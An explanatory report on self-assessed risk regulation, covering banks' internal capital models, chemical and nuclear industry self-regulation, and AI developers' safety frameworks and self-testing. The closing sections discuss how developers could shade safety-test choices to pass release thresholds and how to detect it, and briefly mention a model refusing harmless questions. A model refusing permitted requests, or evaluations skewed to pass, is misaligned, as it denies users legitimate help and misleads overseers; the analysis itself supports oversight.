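A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, shareholders do not bear the full cost of a failure and are tempted to run the bank with less capital than would suit everyone else. Minimum capital rules counter this moral hazard by raising *s*, the share of the harm that the company bears.

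The first international agreement on these rules, known as Basel I after the Swiss city where the regulators' committee meets, dates from 1988. It sorted assets into a few broad classes. Every ordinary loan to a company required capital equal to 8% of the loan's value, so a bank needed €800,000 of capital for a €10 million loan whether the borrower was safe or risky. Riskier borrowers paid more interest, so the rule made lending to them more attractive.

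Basel II, which took effect in 2007, tied the capital requirement to the risk of each loan. Banks could keep using fixed weights or apply to use their own models. In the simpler version of the modelled approach, the bank estimates only the probability that the borrower will default within a year and puts it into a formula that the regulators supply.

Suppose a bank lends €10 million, without collateral, to a company that it estimates has a 0.38% chance of defaulting. The formula gives a default rate of about 8.3% for such companies in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand. The regulators assume that the bank loses 45% of each loan that defaults. Subtracting the losses expected in an ordinary year leaves about 3.6% of the loan, and adjustments for the length of the loan and a general safety margin raise the requirement to 5.19%, or €519,000.

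If the true probability of default is 0.49%, the requirement would be 5.85%, or €585,000. By reporting the lower probability, the bank saves €66,000 of capital, enough to support another €1.3 million of similar lending. Nobody can tell which probability is correct by watching this one borrower, who will most likely repay either way.

Regulators knew that banks would want low risk estimates, and they imposed checks. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve the model for setting capital requirements. The bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year. It also had to move nearly all its loans to the new system within about five years, so that it could not use the models only where they lowered its requirements. These are many of the safeguards that defenders of delegation ask for.

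### What 45 German banks reported

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans to see how well this worked between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, the 45 that adopted the modelled approach accounted for about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so the economists could compare loans within the same bank. For several years, the same bank had some approved portfolios and others still awaiting approval. It reported default probabilities for loans in both, but a lower estimate reduced its capital requirement only in the approved portfolios. German loan contracts also usually treat a company's default on one loan as a default on all its loans, so two banks lending to the same company were estimating the same probability.

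For the same company in the same year, banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29% lower when the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold. The banks rated the loans in approved portfolios as safer, but those loans defaulted more often, at 2.1 to 3.0% a year against 1.9 to 2.6% for loans in portfolios still awaiting approval. The gap persisted through both the recession and the recovery, so an unexpected downturn cannot explain it.

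The understatement was greatest among the loans that looked safest. The formula is steep for these loans, so a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. The table splits the modelled loans into four groups, each with the same number of loans.

| Default probability the bank reported | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured loan | Capital if the bank had used actual defaults |
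|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

On these figures the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they were required to hold against these loans. About €24 billion of the shortfall came from the safest-looking group.

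Several results suggest that incentives were the cause. Banks with thin capital reported lower probabilities of default than well-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. So did banks that depended more heavily on lending for their income. The banks also charged higher interest on the modelled loans even as they reported less risk, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew more about the risk than the banks told the supervisor. The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the rest, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A bank may also charge more because the borrower cannot borrow elsewhere.

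The bias came from new loans, for which the estimates understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more if the loan was made in the year after the reform than if it was made in the year before. Estimates for existing loans hardly changed when a portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. A supervisor would probably have noticed a sudden fall in those estimates, but had nothing to compare a new loan's estimate with.

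Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the cheapest loan and win the business, so the loans on banks' books will carry risk estimates that are too low. This is the lenient-assessor problem from the start of the report, except that borrowers do the choosing and nobody intends to mislead the regulator. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but doubt that it explains everything, because of the interest rates. Either way, the banks had less capital than regulators intended.

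### Where Bamberger's argument holds, and where it needs help

The waiting portfolios are a useful check on Bamberger's argument. The banks rated those loans with models too, and the estimates roughly matched the defaults in 2008 and were slightly too pessimistic afterwards. If mistranslation into code were the main problem, these estimates should also have gone wrong, but they stayed fairly accurate as long as nothing depended on them.

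Complexity still helps to explain why the understatement lasted. Many of the banks had more than 100 models each, with thousands of parameters. Supervisors examined the models one at a time, often with too few defaults to prove that a model was biased, and they could not see the loans' interest rates. Behn and colleagues found the pattern by pooling all the loans.

The regulators had also turned some doubtful assumptions into fixed rules, much as the programmers Bamberger describes do. The Basel formula treats a loan's risk as independent of the bank's other loans. But a bank's tenth loan to shipbuilders adds more risk than its first. The committee knew this, and decided that allowing for it would be too complex for most banks and supervisors.

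The German results cast more doubt on Bamberger's remedies. Supervisors already had the right to inspect and reject the models, so openness towards the regulator did not solve the problem. Nor did human judgment, although the models could take account of the quality of a company's management and a loan officer could override a result that looked wrong. Behn and colleagues suspect that much of the bias got in this way, because a bank can lower its estimates without touching the approved model if its staff leave out unfavourable impressions of the borrower. Human judgment is good at catching a program's mistakes, but it is a poor safeguard when the person exercising it works for an employer who wants a low estimate.

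### Trading losses and shared loans

The incentive to understate risk should be strongest when a bank is short of capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, tested this on banks' trading in shares, bonds and derivatives rather than their loans. Trading portfolios made up about 10% of American banks' assets in 2017, up from 2.5% in the early 1990s, according to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022).

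A bank reports a "value-at-risk" for its trading positions, a loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate figure on two or three of them. Under the rules that applied for most of the period Begley and colleagues studied, regulators set the capital requirement by multiplying the reported figure by three. If losses exceeded the figure on more than four days in a year, regulators raised the multiplier, up to a maximum of four, and after ten such days they could reject the model.

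These penalties can cancel out what a bank gains by understating its risk. Suppose a bank understates its value-at-risk by 20%. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it should expect about eight failures a year, which would raise the multiplier to 3.75. Since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, its capital requirement would then be the same as if it had reported accurately. However, the saving starts at once, while the penalty arrives only after enough bad days have accumulated. Understating risk therefore lets a bank put off holding the full amount of capital, which may be very attractive to a bank that is short of capital today.

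Begley and colleagues studied banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's capital fell, its reported figures failed substantially more often in the next quarter. In their 2014 first draft, they estimated that a fairly typical fall (one standard deviation) tripled the number of failures. The problem was worst at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

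That timing has another possible explanation. A crisis reduces banks' capital and makes markets more volatile in the same months, so even a model built in good faith on data from calmer years would fail more often. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of understating risk changes abruptly. Banks' reporting also jumped at that point, as it should if they were trying to save capital, and market turmoil would not explain such a jump.

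*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) makes a cleaner comparison by using large loans shared by several banks, each of which reports its own estimate of the risk. The borrower is the same, so any disagreement must come from the banks. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. This held after accounting for lasting differences between banks, so the result is not simply due to some banks always being optimistic. The disagreement alone does not show which estimates were right, but the German data, which records defaults, suggests that the lower ones deserve more suspicion.

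At JPMorgan Chase, a risk model erred in the direction that suited the bank. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, exceeded its value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new model, and the office's reported value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate subcommittee that later investigated. The traders kept adding to the position, which eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

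The bank's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The mistake seems to have been accidental, but the inquiry also found some evidence that the bank's model reviewers had hurried because the traders needed relief from the limit. If the error had instead doubled the reported risk, the traders would have had to stop, and somebody would have looked for it that week. When only inconvenient errors get investigated, the honest errors that remain can mostly understate risk.

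### Good rankings and low levels

Defenders of internal models have a good reply, based partly on the same German data. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. A bank that ranks its borrowers well can charge riskier ones more and turn down the riskiest. Basel I gave banks no capital relief for doing either. After the reform, banks that used models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, especially to companies they rated as safe, as regulators had hoped. Behn and colleagues do not assess whether the extra lending was worth the extra fragility.

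A bank's model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default. If company A is twice as likely to default as company B, estimates of 0.2% and 0.1% preserve the order just as well as 1% and 0.5%. The bank needs the ranking to run its business, so it has good reason to get it right. The public depends on the level of the estimates, because that determines how much capital the bank has to absorb losses, and the bank gains if the level is too low. Even if a bank relies on its model every day, that does not prove the model is safe to use for regulation.

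Some of the saving was also deliberate, because regulators set the formula to require slightly less capital on average under the modelled approach, to compensate banks for the cost of building the systems. The modelled approach would have cut the average risk weight (the fraction of a loan that counts towards the 8% requirement) of the loans still waiting for approval from 61.6% to 59%. The loans already under the models had an average weight of 49%. The two groups of loans were not fully comparable, but for the same company in the same year the gap was still about 6.5 percentage points.

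Another defence is that the problem was letting banks write the models, and that supervisors could supply better ones. Behn and colleagues think this would reduce the bias but probably not remove it, since banks would learn which risks the official model missed and lend accordingly. They favour simpler rules with less discretion, and limits on how far banks can use models to reduce the capital they must hold.

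### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee adopted such a limit in December 2017. A bank must count its risks as at least 72.5% of what the standard rules would give, however low its own estimates are. This floor applies to the bank's total rather than to each loan. If all of a bank's loans were like the €10 million loan above, the standard rules would require €800,000 of capital for each, so the floor would be €580,000. Cutting the estimate from 0.49% to 0.38% would then save €5,000 per loan, compared with €66,000 without the floor.

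A floor reduces *G*, the gain from understating risk, whereas most of the arrangements set out earlier try to raise *p*, the chance of detection, or *F*, the penalty. It therefore works even if nobody ever catches the bank, and the regulator does not have to prove that any model is wrong. But it brings back some of the crudeness that people complained about in Basel I, because a bank already at the floor saves nothing by choosing a safer borrower. A bank well above the floor can also still understate its risk until it reaches the floor.

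Governments have been slow to put the floor into effect. The European Union's floor began at 50% in 2025, rises to 55% for 2026 and reaches the full 72.5% only in 2030. Britain's version is due to start in January 2027. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest American banks have faced a stricter rule, which in effect makes them calculate their requirement both ways and meet the higher one. On 19 March 2026 the American agencies proposed new capital rules for banks of all sizes, according to a summary published by Columbia Law School.

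The EU also made an exception that again relies on the banks' own estimates. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may count a loan to a company without a credit rating at 65% of its value instead of 100%, if the bank itself estimates the probability of default at no more than 0.5%. Hardly any of the companies in the German study had ratings. For the €10 million loan, the exception lowers the floor from €580,000 to €377,000, well below the modelled requirement, so the floor has no effect. The exception also gives a bank that believes the probability of default is 0.54% a new reason to report 0.49%.

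### From loan defaults to AI safety tests

A frontier developer that makes a model's release depend on safety tests has a problem much like the banks', because somebody has to turn a broad danger into a number. To apply OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, for example, the company's staff have to decide which exercises resemble a well-defended system and how many successes are enough. A danger that nobody has written a test for doesn't affect the result, and Dombalagian's warning suggests that people may eventually stop thinking of it as part of the job.

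Bias most likely entered the German banks' estimates through inputs that called for judgment, since the banks did not tamper with the approved formula. It could enter a safety test the same way. Testers must choose the model's token budget, for example, and how hard to look for the instructions and tools that bring out its full ability, and each choice can be defended separately. Capital requirements change smoothly with the risk estimate, but a release decision is a yes or a no, so developers would probably be tempted to shade these choices mainly when a model is close to the pass mark.

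Some of the economists' methods for detecting bias could also be used on AI tests. Two assessors could test the same model separately, just as banks that share a loan each rate the same borrower. A regulator could compare the results of tests that decide whether a model is released with those of similar tests that don't affect any decision. It could also look for evidence that serves the same purpose as the interest rates, such as what the developer tells paying customers about the model's skill at finding security flaws. If the sales team promises a capability that the safety team reports the model lacks, one of them is probably wrong.

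AI regulation could also include a version of the capital floor. The law could require certain precautions for every model above a given size, such as strong protection against theft of the model's files, whatever the developer's own tests show. Regulators could relax other requirements for models with good test results, but not these. Like the banking floor, this would be wasteful for models that really are harmless.

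The comparison with banks fails because a bank's risk estimates can be checked against actual defaults. Among 10,000 of the safest-looking German loans, the banks' figures implied about 6 defaults in a year, but the actual rate was equivalent to about 53. There is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. Suppose that a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% per release and the truth is 5%. After 20 releases there is still a 36% chance that no catastrophe has happened, and so nothing would have contradicted the developer's estimate. Ruling out even a 1% risk with the 95% confidence usual in science would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and each release is a different model.

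Lesser harms do leave a record, so investigators can count the break-ins in which criminals used a particular model, or the times outsiders got past its safeguards, and compare the totals with the developer's predictions. Back-checks can show whether a test score was honest. But neither method can show how a given score translates into the probability of a harm that has never happened, and the release decision is supposed to rest on that probability.

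A capital requirement, such as the €519,000 in the example, also absorbs losses, so the bank's owners have some money at stake even if the estimate is bad. A developer that passes its own test sets nothing aside. If the test was wrong, the people harmed have only whatever the courts can recover from the company afterwards.

Bank regulators have faced a milder form of the missing-record problem with loans to large companies and other banks, which seldom default. Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, said in 2014 that default probabilities are hard to assess for such loans. Regulators responded in the 2017 agreement by withdrawing the most flexible type of model for these loans. They left it available for mortgages and small-business loans, where there are plenty of defaults to check it against.

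## Industry self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

German supervisors at least wrote the capital formula and approved the banks' models. Two American industries set out to write and enforce their own standards, each after an accident at one company had harmed all the others. The chemical industry's programme seems to have prevented accidents but not pollution. There is a good case that the nuclear industry's programme made reactors safer, though this cannot be proved.

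### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's own polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little the programme required. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could in principle achieve by using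 less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association threatened to expel persistent offenders but never expelled anyone, and a board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Members had also promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and only 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced visits by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information the programme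 required.

### Who belonged, and what happened to pollution

King and Lenox describe two ways a programme without penalties can fail. Heavy polluters may join because membership makes them look like everyone else. Members may also relax once outsiders stop pressing them, which is moral hazard. Membership then works like insurance, because after an accident the company can argue that it was following accepted practice. Membership can protect poor performers in these ways only if outsiders cannot see each member's record. Other scholars expected regular meetings to shame the laggards and spread better methods even without penalties.

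King and Lenox tested these ideas with a public register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared this with what the plant reported. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to be members, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

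This fits the theory that polluters join to avoid scrutiny, but it doesn't prove it. The association was a century old, so many of its members had joined for other reasons, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies joined in large numbers after 1990 or that cleaner ones left. Members' later performance is stronger evidence against the programme. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period and could easily miss a real effect. None of their tests showed that the programme had sped up its members' improvement.

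*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses more years of data, covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and a better method for separating the programme's effect from the effect of which companies choose to join. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join the programme, but it gives Dow no direct reason to change emissions at its Louisiana plant. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change with the membership predicted by the New Jersey pressure, the programme is probably the cause.

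They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about three and a half years of cuts. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from one of a company's plants to another. If it does, the error probably makes the programme look better than it was.

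The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A simpler comparison of matched plants put the reduction at 0.66 accidents, which would still save $180 million a year.

The difference probably reflects who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company already wants to prevent it and will use good advice from its peers. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. In the earlier inequality, *s* is high for explosions and low for routine emissions, and Responsible Care seems to have helped only where *s* was already high.

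### What certification changed

According to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Companies and outside groups were losing interest. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by accredited outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

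The auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that the company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. A company could be certified without reducing its emissions. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of the study, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

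These results don't rule out a small benefit. Members may also have made the easiest safety improvements before 2005, leaving certification little to add. But that would not explain why members still emitted more pollution than comparable plants. Certifying management systems is not always useless. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical scheme was modelled, found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. The chemical industry's experience shows that an auditor can be independent and do the job faithfully but still check the wrong thing.

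### How nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and by December the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with much of the improvement in reactor safety that followed. The title comes from a utility's chief executive, who told his counterparts that each was "a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident might have persuaded the public to close every reactor in the country, since electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead.

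INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant's equipment, procedures, workers and managers. By 2010 it had made more than 1,200 such visits. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), drawing on Rees, reports that INPO then briefs the operator's chief executive in person, in front of the managers responsible. In a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment", INPO also gathers all the chief executives once a year and shows them every company's grade, from one to five. Those at the top get praise and a plaque, while those at the bottom have to sit through a discussion of their problems.

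The meetings also mean that the people who control the budget know about the problems. The head of American Electric Power said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal-fired units.

At first INPO circulated its inspection reports throughout the industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives worried that frank reports might harm their companies. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its head later said that discussions became more candid. Peers still see the grades, so a company can admit its faults in detail and still be compared with others.

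Poor grades can also cost money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the pressures on operators, and the pro-nuclear commentator Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. Operators also share liability for a large accident at any one plant.

Shame and premiums were not always enough. INPO found that managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant would not enforce proper standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. An industry panel formed by INPO then criticised the company's senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement, and their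 successors carried out INPO's reforms.

INPO cannot close a reactor, but the NRC can. In 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 staff and a budget of $1 billion. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked a forced shutdown as well as embarrassment.

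### How much credit INPO deserves

The risk of an unplanned reactor outage fell faster after Three Mile Island, with the largest reductions at the plants where it had been highest. An NRC staff paper, Michael King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), reports about 60% fewer "precursors", failures that could have contributed to a serious accident, than in 2000. Emergency shutdowns have roughly halved.

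INPO's contribution to this is hard to measure because every operator joined, so members can't be compared with non-members as they could in chemicals. Over the same decades, the NRC also tightened its oversight, larger companies took over many plants, and several states began to reward plants for running reliably. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the reactor's steel lid.

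Taylor and Wolak also warn that operators' incentives have worsened. A regulated utility earned little extra by running a reactor for another day when its safety was in doubt, but many plants now sell power at market prices. At an ordinary price of about $55 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns roughly $40,000 an hour above its running costs. During a shortage in Texas in 2011, the price reached $3,000, at which the same reactor would have earned nearly $3 million an hour.

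Critics object most to INPO's secrecy. Paul Gunter, an anti-nuclear campaigner, cites a 1991 report by Congress's auditors, which found that NRC staff had sometimes drafted public warnings about safety problems and then withdrawn them because INPO had already warned the operators privately. As a result, people living near the plants were not told of the danger. Confidentiality may well make inspections franker, as INPO argues, but that doesn't justify a public agency dropping its own warnings.

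In March 2026 the NRC approved a cut of about 38% in routine inspection hours, citing the industry's strong record, though it will keep at least two inspectors at every plant. It also decided that operators should conduct the mock attacks that test their security, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). If inspectors helped produce the industry's record, that record is a poor reason to cut inspections. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a meeting at which former NRC officials worried about the agency's independence after the government removed a commissioner in 2025. One participant said that some reactor start-ups were unwilling to join INPO.

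### Conditions for self-regulation, and whether AI developers meet them

| Condition | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate after one company's accident | Bhopal hurt every company's reputation, but the economy could not do without chemicals | Another accident could have closed every plant |
| A regulator able to act on the findings | Companies sent their self-assessments to the trade association | The NRC could close a plant, and INPO could tell it what inspectors had found |
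| Measurable performance | Emissions were public, but the programme did not judge members by them | INPO graded every plant, partly on outages and emergency shutdowns |
| Few, known members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every operator: 45 in 1995 and 25 by 2012 |

Because the two industries differ in four ways, comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most. King and Lenox suspect it was the threat of penalties from well-informed outsiders. The conditions also depend on one another. Suppose an accident at one company would cost each of ten rivals $1 billion, and inspecting that company would eliminate a 1% chance of that accident. The inspection is worth $10 million to each rival and $100 million to all ten. If it costs $50 million, no rival will pay for it alone, but ten companies that know one another can agree to split the bill. Hundreds of companies would find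 it much harder to ensure that each paid its share.

Frontier AI developers meet the condition of being few and known, since a handful of companies build the most capable models, but they are not all in one country. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reported growing support for an American self-regulatory body in the same week that the Chinese company Moonshot drew worldwide attention with its Kimi K3 model.

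The AI industry does not meet the condition of measurable performance, at least for catastrophic harm. Testers can score a model's capabilities, but the industry has no equivalent of the NRC's count of precursors, which operators can use to see how close they have come to an accident. Sharing grades at a private meeting of chief executives would do little to embarrass poor performers if each company could dispute the grades.

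American AI developers also had no regulator like the NRC in mid-2026. The federal government had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes these interventions as improvised. By then, the heads of three leading developers were asking for more permanent oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international body to certify companies and countries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he suggested that developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Responsible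 Care illustrates the risk of stopping at voluntary review, although Hassabis's plan allows for the reviews to become compulsory later.

Whether a disaster caused by one AI developer's model would hurt the others is disputed. It could bring restrictions on all of them, but Taylor and Wolak point out that banks escaped the worst of the backlash after the 2008 crisis because people regarded finance as essential, whereas nuclear power had substitutes. As the economy comes to depend more on AI, its developers will become more like the banks. AI developers also compete far more directly than regulated utilities did. Senior staff at several of them warned in a signed statement, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that expects to win a disgraced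 rival's customers has less reason to help pay for that rival's inspection.

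## AI companies that test their own models

Because no American regulator inspects every frontier developer, much of what the public knows about a model's dangers comes from the company that built it. Since 2023 governments have pressed these companies to put their safety practices in writing. The companies first made a list of promises to the White House, then wrote safety frameworks. Two American states have passed laws that hold them to those frameworks.

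### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), to share information about dangers with governments and each other, to protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do. The promises applied only to future models more powerful than existing ones. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

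Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check compliance from outside the companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company arranged external red-teaming and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published up to the end of 2024, and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met.

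The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence. A company that guards its weights well may not want to explain how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some of the 11 also had little to guard, because they mostly did not build models or, like Meta and Stability AI, gave away the weights of their best-known ones. But the method can also overrate a company, since a brief round of red-teaming may earn the same point as a thorough one. The scores do show that, well over a year after most of the companies had signed,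 an outsider often could not tell whether they had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks are more specific than the 2023 promises. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

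A company writing a framework chooses a danger to test for, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a test, such as a trial in which novices plan laboratory work with and without the model. It also sets the threshold at which the model counts as dangerous and decides how to respond if the model reaches it, for example by blocking certain requests, tightening security or delaying the release.

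Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling of the novices' success rate. If 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 7 of 20 succeed with it, the rate has risen by 75%, which is below the threshold. One more success with the model would have reached the threshold, and in groups this small, that difference could easily be luck. The company also decided how many novices to recruit, how long they had and how much training they got in using the model, any of which could have changed the result.

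The company can revise all four choices later. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its framework and said it would deal with the problem through other policies, such as its rules for users. Anthropic made a larger change to its planned response. In its 2023 policy, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic expects to delay mainly if it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company alone to bind itself while competitors continued, and that stopping would not help anyone.

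Kaplan's reason deserves some weight, because a pause by one careful company may do little good if careless ones carry on. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 its models were much more capable, so a pause had become more likely and more expensive. Anthropic replaced the commitment partly with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. These reports would give outsiders more to examine but would not oblige the company to pause.

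A company's own safety framework sometimes makes it more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological misuse, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. The precaution cost Anthropic some money and may have irritated users whose harmless questions the model refused, but it did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

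### Why a company might stop at the paperwork

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use an economic model to explain "proxy compliance", in which a company produces plenty of safety documents but does too little about safety. In the model, a company that sells an AI system to a business chooses how open to be to inspection and how much effort to put into making the system safer. The business then decides how closely to monitor the system. If the system causes harm and evidence comes to light, the company pays a penalty.

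The customer will buy only if the company meets a minimum standard of openness, for instance by supplying certain documents. The company discloses no more than this minimum, because further openness would cost it money and make penalties more likely.

Burnat and Davidson give a numerical example in which the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing. Safety effort, *e*, reduces that chance by the same amount, so an effort of 0.2 brings it down to 40%. Leaving aside the fixed cost of meeting the minimum standard, the company tries to minimise

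½*e*² + (0.6 − *e*)(*p* + *a*)

The first term is the cost of the effort. The second is the expected penalty, where *p* is the chance that evidence emerges through ordinary channels and *a* is the extra exposure from independent audits. A little more effort adds *e* to the cost and saves *p* + *a* in expected penalties, so the company raises its effort until *e* = *p* + *a*.

If there are no audits and the customer cannot easily switch suppliers, *p* is about 0.21, so the company's effort should also be about 0.21. The full solution puts effort slightly higher, at 0.23, because a safer system gives the customer less reason to look for evidence. The chance of harm falls only to 37%, although society would gain from eliminating it. The penalty in this example is as large as the harm, so the shortfall arises because evidence seldom emerges. If the customer can switch suppliers easily, it monitors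 more closely because it can act on what it finds, and the chance of harm falls to 27%. A strong right of independent audit reduces the chance to zero, and a right less than half as strong would do the same.

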